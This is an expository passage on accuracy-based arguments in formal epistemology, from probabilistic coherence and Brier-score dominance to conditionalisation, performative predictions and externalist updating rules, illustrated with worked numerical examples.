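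Credences can break the axioms in other ways. Predd and colleagues consider an event E that cannot happen without another event F. Let E be "the component is cracked" and F be "the component is faulty", where a crack counts as a fault. An agent with credence 0.95 in a crack and 0.55 in a fault is incoherent, because it thinks the narrower claim more likely than the wider one. Credences of 0.6 and 0.9 are coherent, and their Brier scores are lower in every case:

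| What is true of the component | Score for 0.6 in a crack and 0.9 in a fault | Score for 0.95 in a crack and 0.55 in a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked, so faulty | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| Faulty but not cracked | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| Neither | 1.17 | 1.205 |

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, began the study of dominated forecasts, using the quadratic score that Brier had introduced. In 1998 Joyce built on this work to argue that incoherent credences are defective purely as beliefs. He proposed conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet and proved that, on such measures, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every world. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, published in 2009, he concedes that his conditions were "not all well justified" and stronger than the proof required. Predd and colleagues prove the result for every strictly proper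 measure that is continuous and adds up the scores of individual credences. They also prove that no other credences do at least as well as a coherent set in every world. Pettigrew's 2016 version rests on the axioms described above. Deriving a norm from the theorem also requires a principle Joyce calls Admissibility, under which credences are irrational if some alternative is at least as accurate in every world and more accurate in one.

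The second half of the theorem matters because incoherence would hardly be a defect if coherent credences were dominated too. This half follows from strict propriety. Suppose some alternative credences were at least as accurate as a coherent agent's in every world. The agent would expect them to be at least as accurate as its own, whatever probabilities it gave the worlds. But under a strictly proper measure, a coherent agent expects any alternative to be less accurate than its own credences, so no such alternative exists.

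### The geometry of the proof

The first half can be pictured using a square, with the credence in p along the horizontal side and the credence in not-p up the vertical side. The two possible worlds are the corners (1, 0), where p is true, and (0, 1), where p is false. The coherent credences are the points on the diagonal between those corners, since the two credences add up to 1 only there. The Brier score of a point is its squared distance from the corner for the actual world.

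The incoherent agent is at (0.6, 0.6), off the diagonal. The nearest point on the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), and the line between the two points meets the diagonal at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either corner is the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that corner plus the squared length of the connecting line. Here, 0.52 = 0.50 + 0.02, so moving to (0.5, 0.5) reduces the agent's squared distance by 0.02 whichever corner is actual.

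With n propositions, the square becomes an n-dimensional cube. Each possible world is a corner, but many corners aren't possible worlds. For example, no world makes "cracked" true and "faulty" false. De Finetti proved that credences are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the corners that are possible worlds. These averages form the convex hull of those corners, a shape without dents. An incoherent agent's credences are a point outside this shape. The nearest point in the shape is closer to every possible world than the agent's point is, because the lines from the nearest point to the agent's point and to any possible world meet at a right angle or wider.

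For other strictly proper measures, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a quantity called a Bregman divergence. Take the score that an agent with credence x expects for itself, turn it upside down, and plot it against x. For the Brier score this gives the curve x² − x, and for any strictly proper measure it gives a curve that bends upwards throughout. Draw the tangent at x. The divergence from x to another point y is the height of the curve above that tangent at y. For the Brier score this works out as (y − x)², the ordinary squared distance. Bregman divergences satisfy a version of Pythagoras's theorem. If g is the coherent point with the smallest divergence from an incoherent point f, then

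divergence(world, g) ≤ divergence(world, f) − divergence(g, f)

for every possible world. The last term is positive, so g is more accurate than f in all of them. When a measure has infinite values, as the logarithmic score does, Predd and colleagues handle the extreme credences separately.

Their proof assumes that inaccuracy is additive, which is one of the assumptions Norton disputes. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later work that reaches the same conclusion from much weaker conditions. The argument for coherence therefore does not require additivity, though it still requires some condition like propriety.

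### The charge of circularity

Norton argues that the choice of measure builds in the conclusion that credences should be coherent. He changes only the power in the Brier score. With two possible outcomes, the argument for coherence works for any power above 1, so the example of 0.6 and 0.6 doesn't reveal the problem. With three or more outcomes, it works only for a power of 2. Suppose a lottery has 28 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and the measure raises distances to the fourth power. Credences of 1/28 in each ticket then score 0.86 whichever ticket wins. Credences of 1/4 in each, which add up to 7, score 0.42, which is lower and so better. On this measure, the incoherent agent dominates the coherent one. Powers closer to 2 have a smaller effect but still break the argument. With three outcomes and a power of 2.01, the equal credences that score best add up to about 1.005.

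Norton concludes that the idea of accuracy settles very little. Measures that use powers above 2, powers below 2 or straight distance all balance credit for confidence in truths against penalties for confidence in falsehoods, and he sees no obviously right balance. He thinks the usual conditions on measures seem natural only to someone already committed to probabilities. He makes the same complaint about Joyce's weighted dice, since Joyce requires a measure to allow every coherent set of credences to be rational but doesn't require this for incoherent ones. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew had objected to a similar condition of Joyce's in 2010 because it gives probability functions a privileged status.

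Norton expects every such proof to fail, because a deductive argument must have premises at least as strong as its conclusion. But this is true of all valid arguments, including good ones. The test of such a proof is whether someone could have a reason to accept its premises before accepting its conclusion. Joyce can use the lottery to supply one. Someone who knows that the lottery is fair has good grounds for a credence of 1/28 in each ticket, and a measure on which 1/4 is better whichever ticket wins seems not to reflect what credences are for. Norton would reply that we react this way only because we are used to probabilities.

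A better reply starts from Gibbard's tickets. The losses in that example, (1 − c)²/2 and c²/2, come from adding up what the agent paid and what it received. The calculation uses no probability for heads and does not assume that the agent's credences in heads and tails add up to 1. The losses are quadratic because they build up evenly as the agent's credence moves away from the truth value. No distribution of prices would have produced a fourth power in both outcomes. This gives a reason to prefer strictly proper measures without starting from a preference for coherent credences. It does assume that an agent's credence is the price up to which it should buy, and someone who thinks of credences differently may reject that. Norton is right that closeness to the truth does not by itself lead to the probability axioms, since the argument also needs a claim about what credences do.

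### Choosing an alternative

The dominance theorem establishes that a better set of credences exists, but usually there are many. An agent with credence 0.8 in p and 0.8 in not-p has a Brier score of 0.68 in both worlds. Every coherent agent whose credence in p lies between about 0.42 and 0.58 dominates it. The result of the construction in the proof also depends on the accuracy measure. For credences of 0.9 in p and 0.3 in not-p, it gives 0.8 in p under the Brier score and about 0.82 under the logarithmic score. One might object that an agent is hardly at fault for not switching when nothing determines what it should switch to.

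Joyce answers that a poor score is a criticism of the agent's beliefs. Believing is not an action, he says, and the criticism does not imply that the agent should have done anything differently. This seems right. Someone who believes that a meeting is on Tuesday and also that it is on Wednesday has made a mistake, even though the inconsistency does not determine which belief to give up. But this indeterminacy limits what the theorem can contribute to self-correction. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p because it overlooked strong evidence for p. The proper repair might be 0.9 and 0.1. Those credences do not dominate the old ones, since they would score worse if p were false (1.62 against 0.52). A program that automatically moved the agent to 0.5 and 0.5 would make it coherent but would not correct for the evidence it overlooked.

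### The demand for logical omniscience

The proof also assumes that the possible worlds are known. Joyce states in a footnote that his framework gives logically equivalent propositions the same probability, however hard it may be to see that they are equivalent. For example, let p be the claim that the smallest prime factor of some 600-digit number ends in 3. A system that can't factor the number might sensibly have a credence of about 0.25 in p. But if mathematical truths count as logical truths, p has the same truth value in every possible world, so the only coherent credence is 1 if p is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.25 is dominated by the correct one, which the system has no practical way of finding.

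No computing system can meet this standard in general. No algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is a logical truth, and many questions that an algorithm could settle would take far too long. A weaker standard counts every combination of truth values that the agent has not yet ruled out as possible. The geometric argument holds for any finite set of corners, so an agent that is incoherent relative to those combinations is still dominated relative to them. But an agent that has not noticed that one claim implies another can then have more credence in the first than in the second without violating the weaker standard, which requires credences to fit together only as far as the agent has worked out the connections between claims. A language model can be asked about almost anything, so it never finishes working out those connections.

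### Credences without precise values

The theorem also assumes that each credence is a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that no accuracy measure makes imprecise credences, which are ranges such as 0.3 to 0.6, strictly immodest. Horowitz notes that on the usual accounts, an agent with imprecise credences will regard some precise credences as neither better nor worse than its own. Someone who insists on strict immodesty must therefore say that imprecise credences are irrational, even when the evidence seems too thin to support a precise number. The alternative is to accept Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's milder form of immodesty for these agents.

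### What coherence contributes to self-trust

An incoherent agent can rate a different credence above its own. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails, and uses these as weights to compare possible credences c in heads. The weighted sum of squared errors, 0.6(1 − c)² + 0.6c², is smallest at c = 0.5, so the agent would rate 0.5 above its actual credence of 0.6. Norton points out that such a sum is not really an expectation, because the weights do not add up to 1, and it is unclear what the result means. Either way, the agent has no favourable assessment of its own credences to rely on.

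Under a strictly proper measure, every coherent agent expects its own credences to be more accurate than any alternative. An agent with credence 0.6 in heads expects a Brier score of 0.24 for its own credence and 0.33 for a credence of 0.9. An agent with credence 0.9 expects 0.09 for its own credence and 0.18 for 0.6. The second agent expects to be more accurate because it is more confident in heads, but its confidence is not evidence of how the coin behaves. Choosing between the two agents would require evidence about the coin, such as a record of earlier tosses.

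## The accuracy argument for conditionalisation

When evidence arrives, an agent has to change its credences, and coherence alone puts almost no limit on how. An agent inspecting a component could have credence 0.3 in a fault, see a positive test result, and lower its credence to 0.05, while obeying the probability axioms both before and after the test. Ruling out such a response requires an argument about updating rules. Greaves and Wallace (2006) give the standard one in *Justifying conditionalisation*. They prove that an agent choosing how to respond to future evidence will expect to be most accurate if it plans to conditionalise.

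### The theorem and its assumptions

The agent starts with coherent credences and is about to learn which one of several propositions is true. These propositions form a *partition*: exactly one of them is true in each possible world. In the component example, they are "the test is positive" and "the test is negative". A plan is an updating rule that the agent intends to follow, and it gives the coherent credences to adopt after learning each proposition. The agent judges a plan by its expected inaccuracy.

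The theorem is that if the inaccuracy measure is strictly proper, planning to conditionalise has lower expected inaccuracy than any other plan. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew and Briggs 2018) also addresses cells to which the agent gives credence 0. Conditional credences are undefined there, so any plan for such a cell counts as conditionalising, and the choice doesn't affect expected inaccuracy.

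This way of scoring a plan assumes that the agent will know which cell it is in and then adopt the credences it planned to have. An agent that misreads the test or makes an arithmetic error might not do so. The calculation also assumes that the agent's credences don't affect which propositions are true. Michael Rescorla noticed a further assumption, that whatever the agent becomes certain of is true. Pettigrew (2020) shows how to remove this assumption from a related argument about dominance.

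### The proof, with the component

The agent's prior covers four possibilities. For each one, the table gives the Brier score of the agent's credence that there is a fault, under three plans.

| Component and result | Agent's credence in this case | Conditionalise (0.774 or 0.087) | Ignore the test (0.3) | Treat the test as infallible (1 or 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, positive | 0.24 | 0.051 | 0.49 | 0 |
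| Sound, positive | 0.07 | 0.599 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Faulty, negative | 0.06 | 0.834 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Sound, negative | 0.63 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0 |
| **Expected inaccuracy** | | **0.109** | **0.21** | **0.13** |

To see why no plan can beat 0.109, take the two positive cases by themselves. If the plan assigns credence c to a fault after a positive result, these cases contribute

0.24(1 − c)² + 0.07c²

to the total. Dividing by 0.31, the agent's credence in a positive result, gives 0.774(1 − c)² + 0.226c². This is the expected inaccuracy of c for an agent whose credence in a fault is 0.774. By strict propriety, that agent expects 0.774 to do best, so the contribution is smallest when c = 0.774. The same reasoning gives 0.087 for the negative cases. A plan can set its two credences independently, so the best plan combines the best choice in each cell.

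The general proof has the same two steps. Write p for the prior and q_E for the credences planned for cell E. The plan's expected inaccuracy is

Σ_E p(E) × [ Σ_w p(w | E) × inaccuracy of q_E in w ]

where the inner sum runs over the worlds in E. The expression in brackets is the expected inaccuracy of q_E by the lights of p(· | E), the prior conditionalised on E. Those conditional credences are coherent, so strict propriety makes the bracket smallest when q_E is p(· | E) and at no other point. The proof therefore needs the measure to favour the credences the agent would have after each possible result, as well as its present ones.

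If a plan departs from conditionalisation, each cell adds its probability times the squared gap between the planned credence and the conditional one to the expected Brier score. Treating the test as infallible therefore raises the expected score by 0.31 × 0.226² + 0.69 × 0.087² = 0.021, from 0.109 to 0.13.

The proof does not depend on what the scores measure. Peter Brown used the same reasoning about practical choices in 1976, and *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out his version, which also works cell by cell. Suppose that scrapping a component costs £60 and shipping a faulty one costs £100. After a positive result, the agent's prior implies an expected cost of £77.40 for shipping, so it should scrap. An agent that planned to have credence 0.5 that the component is faulty would estimate the cost at £50 and ship. Averaged over both test results, this mistake costs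 £5.40 by the agent's own prior. If scrapping cost £90, the agent would ship with either credence, so the difference would do no harm. Brown showed that for every plan other than conditionalising, there is some set of options on which the agent expects to do worse than it would by conditionalising.

### The expected posterior equals the prior

Before the test, the agent can work out what its credence in a fault will be on average:

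0.31 × 0.774 + 0.69 × 0.087 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3

The agent's expected credence after conditionalising equals its present credence. This holds for any proposition A and any partition, because p(E) × p(A | E) is p(A and E), and adding up p(A and E) over the cells gives p(A). Probability theorists call a sequence of estimates with this property a *martingale*.

The agent can still think that its credence in a fault will probably fall, because it considers a negative result more than twice as likely as a positive one. But a negative result would lower the credence by 0.213 and a positive one would raise it by 0.474, so the expected change is zero when each is weighted by its probability. An agent that plans to conditionalise therefore cannot design a series of tests that it expects, on average, to make it more confident of a fault.

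The martingale property is a quick way to catch some bad plans, but a plan can satisfy it without responding sensibly to evidence. Treating the test as infallible gives an average of 0.31 instead of 0.3, so that plan fails. Ignoring the test gives 0.3 and passes, as does the perverse plan of moving to 0.1 after a positive result and 0.39 after a negative one.

### Judging the prior and the plan together

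Greaves and Wallace use the agent's prior to calculate the expected accuracy of every updating plan, and Pettigrew and Briggs ask why the prior should set the standard. If the reason is that the evidence uniquely supports that prior, the argument applies only to agents with such a prior. If the reason is that the prior is the agent's own, failing to conditionalise is like buying a lottery ticket. The agent expects to end up with less accurate beliefs than if it had conditionalised, but its choice is not inconsistent and sometimes makes its beliefs more accurate.

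Some decision theorists also deny that a rational agent must minimise expected loss, because it may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the table, the worst score is 0.834 for conditionalising and 0.49 for ignoring the test, so a sufficiently cautious agent might prefer to ignore the test.

Pettigrew and Briggs avoid both difficulties by scoring the prior and the plan as a package. A package's inaccuracy in a world is the prior's inaccuracy there plus the inaccuracy of the credences the plan produces there. They prove that, if the measure is strictly proper, continuous and additive, any package in which the plan does not conditionalise the prior is dominated by a coherent package in which it does. Pettigrew later described this as condemning the combination of prior and plan, rather than condemning the plan from the prior's point of view.

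Suppose the agent has its usual prior but plans to move its credence that the component is faulty only to 0.5 after a positive test. To keep the arithmetic short, we score only three of its credences: 0.24 that the component is faulty and will test positive, 0.07 that it is sound and will test positive, and the planned 0.5, which counts only if the test is positive. A rival set of credences has 0.195, 0.13 and 0.6 instead, and its plan does conditionalise, since 0.195/(0.195 + 0.13) = 0.6.

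| What happens | Score for 0.24, 0.07 and 0.5 | Score for 0.195, 0.13 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, positive | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Sound, positive | 1.173 | 1.155 |
| Negative | 0.063 | 0.055 |

The rival does better in every case, but it changes the prior as well as the plan. Correcting only the plan, from 0.5 to 0.774, would not dominate, because if a sound component tested positive, the later credence would score worse (0.599 instead of 0.25). The dominance argument therefore shows that the prior and the plan do not fit together, but not which the agent should change. Greaves and Wallace do identify the plan as the part to change, because they take the prior as given.

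The proof extends the geometry of the argument for coherence. The prior and all the planned credences form one row of numbers. Each world has a copy of this row in which truth values replace the prior and the credences planned for that world's cell, while the other entries stay the same. A coherent package conditionalises exactly when its row is the weighted average of these copies, with the prior's credences in the worlds as weights. If q is the planned credence in a fault after a positive test, its average is 0.69q + 0.24, because q stays unchanged in the negative cases and becomes 1 if the component is faulty and tests positive. Setting this equal to q gives 0.774. A row that is not such an average lies outside the shape the copies form, and moving it to the nearest point of that shape improves its score in every world.

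Pettigrew and Briggs also claimed that no alternative to a coherent, conditionalising package is at least as accurate in every world and more accurate in at least one. This claim fails when the agent gives a cell credence 0, because the agent can then plan to ignore that evidence and still count as conditionalising. In *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance*, Rooyakkers (2024) corrects the theorem, based partly on work by Nielsen, by also requiring the plan for each cell to assign credence 1 to that cell.

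Lewis devised an older argument for a similar conclusion, using bets. It assumes that an agent will buy or sell a bet at the price its credences imply. Before the test, the agent in the table would pay 77.4p for a ticket that returns £1 if the component is faulty and tests positive, and refunds the 77.4p if the test is negative. After a positive result, the agent would follow its plan and sell the ticket for 50p, losing 27.4p. If a bookmaker also sells the agent, for 8.5p, a ticket that pays 27.4p if the test is positive, the agent loses 8.5p overall whatever the result. The accuracy version replaces lost money with lost accuracy, so it also applies to an agent that never bets.

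### From planning to doing

Suppose the agent has made its plan and the test comes back positive. One reason to move to 0.774 is that it planned to, and some philosophers hold that abandoning a plan is irrational when nothing unforeseen has happened. In *Learning and Value Change*, Gallow (2019) objects to this using Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers someone a fortune for intending, at midnight, to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day. The money depends only on the intention, so forming it may be rational, but by morning the person no longer has any reason to drink. Gallow adds that an agent concerned only with accuracy does not value keeping to plans for their own sake.

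One could instead treat the plan as a disposition, so that an agent with the right plan automatically makes the right change. Rooyakkers points out that this works only for agents whose dispositions fully determine what they do. A program with the two posteriors written into its code would qualify, but people often fail to do what they intended.

If the plan has no authority, the agent might evaluate its options afresh once the result is in. Suppose it does so using its prior, which gives a fault 0.3. Moving to 0.774 then has an expected inaccuracy of 0.21 + (0.774 − 0.3)² = 0.435, while staying at 0.3 has 0.21. Strict propriety guarantees that keeping the prior always minimises expected inaccuracy when the prior is used to calculate it. As Gallow observes, an agent that reasoned this way would refuse to learn from experience. The planning argument avoids the problem because a plan can specify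 different credences to adopt after different results. An agent choosing a single set of credences after the test needs a reason to disregard the worlds where the test was negative.

Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed in 2010 that the agent should leave those worlds out of the sum. It would then minimise 0.24(1 − c)² + 0.07c², which gives c = 0.774. Gallow accepts the mathematics but has two objections. The weights add to 0.31 rather than 1, so the sum is not an expectation, and the usual reasons for minimising expected loss do not apply to it. More importantly, the instruction to ignore worlds incompatible with the evidence is itself a rule about evidence, and the argument was supposed to derive such a rule from the pursuit of accuracy. Pettigrew gave up the argument for a time but defends it again in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023).

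A second proposal by Leitgeb and Pettigrew kept all the worlds in the sum but considered only credences that are certain of the evidence. With the Brier score applied to credences in individual worlds, this leads to absurd results. Gallow adapts an example of Levinstein's in which a prize is behind the left door (credence 0.6) or the right door (0.4), and the agent has an unrelated credence of 0.05 that ghosts exist. When the agent learns that the prize is on the right, it must divide the lost 0.6 equally between the remaining possibilities, "right and ghosts" and "right and no ghosts", which raises its credence in ghosts to 0.32. If the agent had distinguished two kinds of ghost, that credence would have risen to 0.42.

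Gallow's own proposal is that learning changes what the agent values. After a positive result, the agent should stop caring how accurate it is in worlds where the result was negative, so every credence gets the same constant score k there. Its expected loss is then

0.24(1 − c)² + 0.07c² + 0.69k

The weights now add up to 1, so this is a true expectation. The last term doesn't depend on c, so the minimum is again at 0.774. Gallow argues that an agent can stop caring about worlds to which it still gives credence 0.69 because it has learned that they are not actual, which is reason enough whatever its earlier credence in them. He compares this to how tasting a food can justify valuing it more or less.

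This repairs the first fault in Leitgeb and Pettigrew's argument, but the second remains in a different form. Gallow grants that rules about evidence may govern which changes in value are rational. An agent that saw a positive result and stopped caring about the *positive* worlds would still minimise its new expected loss, at a credence of 0.087. We can explain what is wrong with that agent only by saying that evidence should guide what it cares about. Gallow has shown that the rest of conditionalisation follows once this is granted, but accuracy alone does not establish that claim.

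Rooyakkers combines Gallow's idea with a dominance argument. He scores the pair of credences an agent actually has before and after learning E, but counts the later credences only in worlds where E is true. A pair that fails to conditionalise is then dominated, and the argument doesn't need to mention a plan. The three opinions in the second table also illustrate this if 0.5 is the credence the agent actually adopted after a positive test.

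The argument gives a reason for consistency between the two times, but it does not show that an agent that has just seen the result should move to 0.774. The agent can no longer change its earlier 0.24 and 0.07, and with those fixed, 0.774 does not dominate 0.5, as the case of the sound component showed. Pettigrew and Briggs make the same reservation about their own argument. In their example, someone buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning, changes their mind, and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. Never buying them would have been better however things turned out, but selling may still be sensible, because changing one's mind is not irrational.

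Rooyakkers also applies his argument to forgetting. If an agent loses evidence E, it should adopt credences that would return to its old ones if it learned E again. An agent at 0.774 that loses its record of the test could therefore go back to 0.3. This result and his result about learning follow from the same premises, so anyone who accepts those premises has to accept both.

### When a credence affects what is true

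The theorem weights each world by its prior probability, whichever credences the agent is considering. This is a mistake if adopting a credence changes how likely the worlds are. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, describes a yoga student whose perfectly reliable teacher tells her that only self-doubt could stop her doing a handstand. Her chance of success will equal whatever credence in success she adopts. If her prior credence in success given such information was 0.5, conditionalisation requires her to adopt a credence of 0.5 after hearing it.

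If she adopts credence n, her expected inaccuracy is n(1 − n)² + (1 − n)n², which simplifies to n(1 − n). This peaks at 0.25 when n = 0.5 and is 0 when n = 0 or n = 1. To be accurate, she should become certain of either success or failure, and it doesn't matter which. Carr notes that the two main forms of decision theory agree here. Causal theory looks at what an act would bring about, and evidential theory looks at what it would indicate.

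The usual calculation instead fixes the chance of success at 0.5 and minimises 0.5(1 − n)² + 0.5n², which gives n = 0.5. The theorem is therefore still mathematically valid, but its "expected inaccuracy" is no longer the inaccuracy the student should expect.

Hilary Greaves accepted extreme credences in cases like the handstand, but in 2013 she described a case in which pursuing accuracy seems plainly irrational. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and the chance that each will come out is 1 minus half of Emily's credence that the first child is there. If she is certain of what she sees, each of the ten has a chance of 0.5, and the lowest Brier score she can expect is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she has credence 0 that the first child is there, all ten are sure to come out. She can then be certain that they will, and she scores only 1, for her error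 about the first child. Maximising her overall accuracy would therefore require her to deny that the child she sees is there.

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, answer Greaves by distinguishing a state of belief from the act of adopting it. They argue that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, not make the world fit them, so we should judge Emily's credences by how well they fit and disregard their effects. Carr also thinks that epistemologists should keep the usual calculation, but she points out that the rule supporting conditionalisation then needs its own justification. "Believe whatever will make you most accurate" is an obvious rule for someone who aims at the truth, and the rule that supports conditionalisation differs from it in cases like Emily's.

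Forecasters can face this problem when people act on their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability q that a bank will fail this month. Worried depositors withdraw their money, making the chance of failure 0.2 + 0.6q. Only q = 0.5 matches the chance it produces, but it has the worst expected Brier score, 0.25. Announcing 0 makes the chance of failure 0.2, and announcing 1 makes it 0.8. Both announcements have an expected score of 0.2.

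A forecaster with private opinions could announce 0 while having credence 0.2 in failure. Its credence would be correct, and only its announcement would be misleading. But if people read the forecaster's credences directly, as they might read a program's estimates, it has no separate announcement to adjust. It could match the chance at 0.5 or get a better expected score at 0 or 1, but not both.

One remedy is to ask for forecasts of an outcome conditional on an action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers such forecasts, scored by the action and outcome that occur. The forecaster could give one probability that the bank will fail if depositors withdraw their money and another if they don't. If the forecaster's announcement affects the bank only through the depositors' decision, neither probability depends on what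 it announces. In the paper, a scoring rule for these forecasts counts as strictly proper only if every forecast with the best expected score is correct, including about actions that nobody took. This condition is demanding because each occasion reveals the outcome of only one action.

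## When the agent cannot tell what it has learned

The theorem for conditionalisation assumes that the propositions an agent might learn form a partition, like the two results of the component test, and that the agent learns the true one. Many sources of evidence don't fit this description. They produce a message in some circumstances and nothing in others, and an agent that receives nothing may not notice.

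*Internalism* about evidence is the view that an agent's evidence always settles what its evidence is. If E is everything the agent has learned, then E entails that E is everything it has learned. *Externalists* deny this. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, describes a case from Timothy Williamson that supports externalism. Someone who looks at a red wall in white light learns that the wall is red. Someone who looks at a white wall in red light can't learn that her wall is red, because it isn't, but her experience doesn't rule out that it is red and that she has learned this. She therefore can't tell what she has learned. An internalist would reply that both people learn only that the wall looks red.

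### A green or red light

Suppose a light is equally likely to be green or red. An agent's credence in some proposition p is 0.8 conditional on the light being green and 0.2 conditional on its being red, so its overall credence is 0.5. The agent learns that the light is green if it is, and learns nothing if it is red.

An agent that conditionalises on what it learns will move to 0.8 when the light is green. When the light is red, it has nothing to conditionalise on and stays at 0.5. Its expected Brier score is 0.16 in the green case and 0.25 in the red case, which averages to

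0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.205

The agent could instead conditionalise on the fact that it learned what it did. "I learned nothing" is true only when the light is red, so conditionalising on it changes the agent's credence to 0.2. The expected score is then 0.16 in both cases, and conditionalising on what it learns is no longer the most accurate rule.

The proof in the last section does not apply here because the two things the agent might learn do not form a partition. Learning nothing amounts to learning a proposition that is true whatever happens, including when the light is green. The martingale property fails for the same reason. An agent that conditionalises on what it learns has credence 0.5 in p before looking, but it expects its credence afterwards to be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

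### Schoenfield's theorem

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proves that the light example is typical. Let L(E) be the proposition that E is the strongest thing the agent learns. The propositions an agent might learn can overlap, but the L(E) form a partition, because exactly one of them is true as long as learning nothing counts as a possibility. An updating rule supplies one set of credences for each E, so it also supplies one for each L(E), and the cell-by-cell proof works with L(E) in place of E. On any strictly proper measure, the most accurate response to learning E is to conditionalise on L(E). Schultheis calls this rule *metaconditionalisation*.

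The two rules agree whenever the agent is certain beforehand that it will learn E if and only if E is true. They can give different credences if the agent might fail to learn a truth, as with the light, or might learn a falsehood. Suppose that in a tenth of the cases where the light is red, the agent learns "the light is green". Conditionalising on that evidence still gives p a credence of 0.8. Metaconditionalising gives green a credence of 0.5/0.55 = 0.909, and p a credence of about 0.745.

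One could try to restore the partition by describing the evidence more cautiously. Schoenfield considers someone about to turn on a radio who might learn that it is raining in Singapore. It could be raining there without her learning it, so perhaps she really learns that the radio is reporting rain. But she might hear only static while the report goes out, so perhaps she learns only that she has an experience of hearing the report. Even this doesn't quite work, because people fail to notice some features of their experiences, such as the newsreader's accent or a pause before "Singapore". To secure the partition this way, she would have to be certain in advance that she could learn only about her own experience, and that she would learn everything about it that she could.

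### The commitment to introspection

Conditionalising on a proposition makes an agent certain of it. If the rational rule is always the one that maximises expected accuracy, then an agent that learns E must become certain that it learned E. Schoenfield generalises the point: on the same assumption, a rational agent is certain of the facts that determine which credences are rational for it exactly when those facts hold. Much of accuracy-first epistemology makes this assumption, so its supporters must accept a strong claim about self-knowledge. Schoenfield doesn't take a side, and someone who finds the claim incredible can treat it as a reason to reject the assumption.

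Limiting an agent to rules it can competently carry out would exclude metaconditionalisation if the agent sometimes can't tell that it has learned nothing. Aaron Bronfman made a proposal along these lines, but Schoenfield points out that agents can be wrong about their own abilities. A parent might reasonably believe that, whatever she sees, she will be certain that her child is the best player on the team. If she should consider only the rules she believes she can follow, she is rationally required to be certain that the child is the best, even if she turns out to be capable of seeing that the child is mediocre.

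Schoenfield also argues that Greaves and Wallace had in mind an ideal processor of information. Such an agent may know very little, but it can perform any operation on the information it has, including going from E to L(E). This is convincing for a program that stores each input and can check whether it is empty, but less convincing for the person looking at the white wall, who can't begin the operation because she doesn't know which input to perform it on.

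### Gallow's rule

Gallow argues that externalists have their own reason to stop conditionalising, a reason he takes from Bernhard Salow. Someone would like to believe that he is popular, but his credence that he is popular is only 1/3. He asks a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under cup 2 if he is popular, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between cup 1 and cup 3. The friend then lifts whichever of cups 1 and 3 is empty, choosing at random if both are. Suppose that all he learns is that the ball is not under cup 1. Conditionalising on that raises his credence that the ball is under cup 2, and so that he is popular, to 1/2. Learning that it is not under cup 3 would have the same effect. He is therefore bound to become more confident whether or not he is popular, and by repeating the procedure he can raise his credence to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9.

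The trick would fail if he could also consider which cup his friend chose to lift. He had an even chance of seeing cup 1 lifted whether or not he was popular, so his credence should stay at 1/3. Externalists think that people sometimes lack this further evidence about what they have learned. Salow concludes that externalism is false, since no rational person could plan to deceive himself in this way. Gallow concludes instead that externalists need another updating rule.

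He illustrates it with a person in a room with a screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen displays a number from 1 to 4, and the person tries to press the matching button. The buttons are close together and the person's hands shake, so he sometimes presses a neighbouring button without realising it. Although he can't control which button he will press, he chooses beforehand what credences each button will give him.

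The screen represents what experience teaches, and the buttons are the agent's planned responses. Gallow proves that the most accurate credence in a proposition A to attach to button e is

Σ_f p(A | experience taught f) × p(experience taught f | the agent pressed button e)

This is an average of the credences that would suit each possible lesson, weighted by how likely that lesson is given the button. The result holds for any strictly proper measure that adds up the scores of individual credences, provided each score depends only on the credence and the truth value. Suppose the numbers on the screen are the positions of a clock hand, all equally likely, and the person presses the right button 80% of the time and each neighbour 10% of the time. When the person presses button 2, the agent should then have a credence of 0.8 in position 2, 0.1 in each of positions 1 and 3, and 0 in position 4.

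If an agent is certain of pressing the right button, Gallow's rule is the same as metaconditionalisation. Gallow's rule also has the martingale property in general, so it doesn't allow Salow's trick.

### Adopting a rule and following it

Several philosophers think Schoenfield's theorem forces externalists to say either that conditionalisation is not the rational rule or that the rational rule is not the most accurate one. Schultheis rejects the usual argument for this because the theorem compares the accuracy of *following* different rules, whereas an agent can only choose which rule to *adopt*. In her example, someone glimpses an unmarked clock at 4:05 and thereby learns that the time is between 4:04 and 4:06. She may take her evidence to be that the time is between 4:05 and 4:07, and conditionalise on that. Externalists think that even ideally rational agents make such mistakes, so they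 can accept Schoenfield's theorem about following metaconditionalisation but deny that adopting it would be more accurate.

Schultheis then rebuilds the dilemma without assuming that agents are infallible. She assumes instead that the agent is sufficiently confident, though perhaps not certain, that it will identify its evidence correctly and so follow the rule it adopts. She considers a variant of metaconditionalisation in which the agent conditionalises on both having learned E and having identified its evidence correctly. If the agent were certain of identifying its evidence correctly, Schoenfield's theorem would apply and the variant would beat conditionalisation wherever the two differ. The expected inaccuracy of adopting each rule changes continuously as the agent's confidence falls below 1, so the variant must still be better for some range of confidence just below 1.

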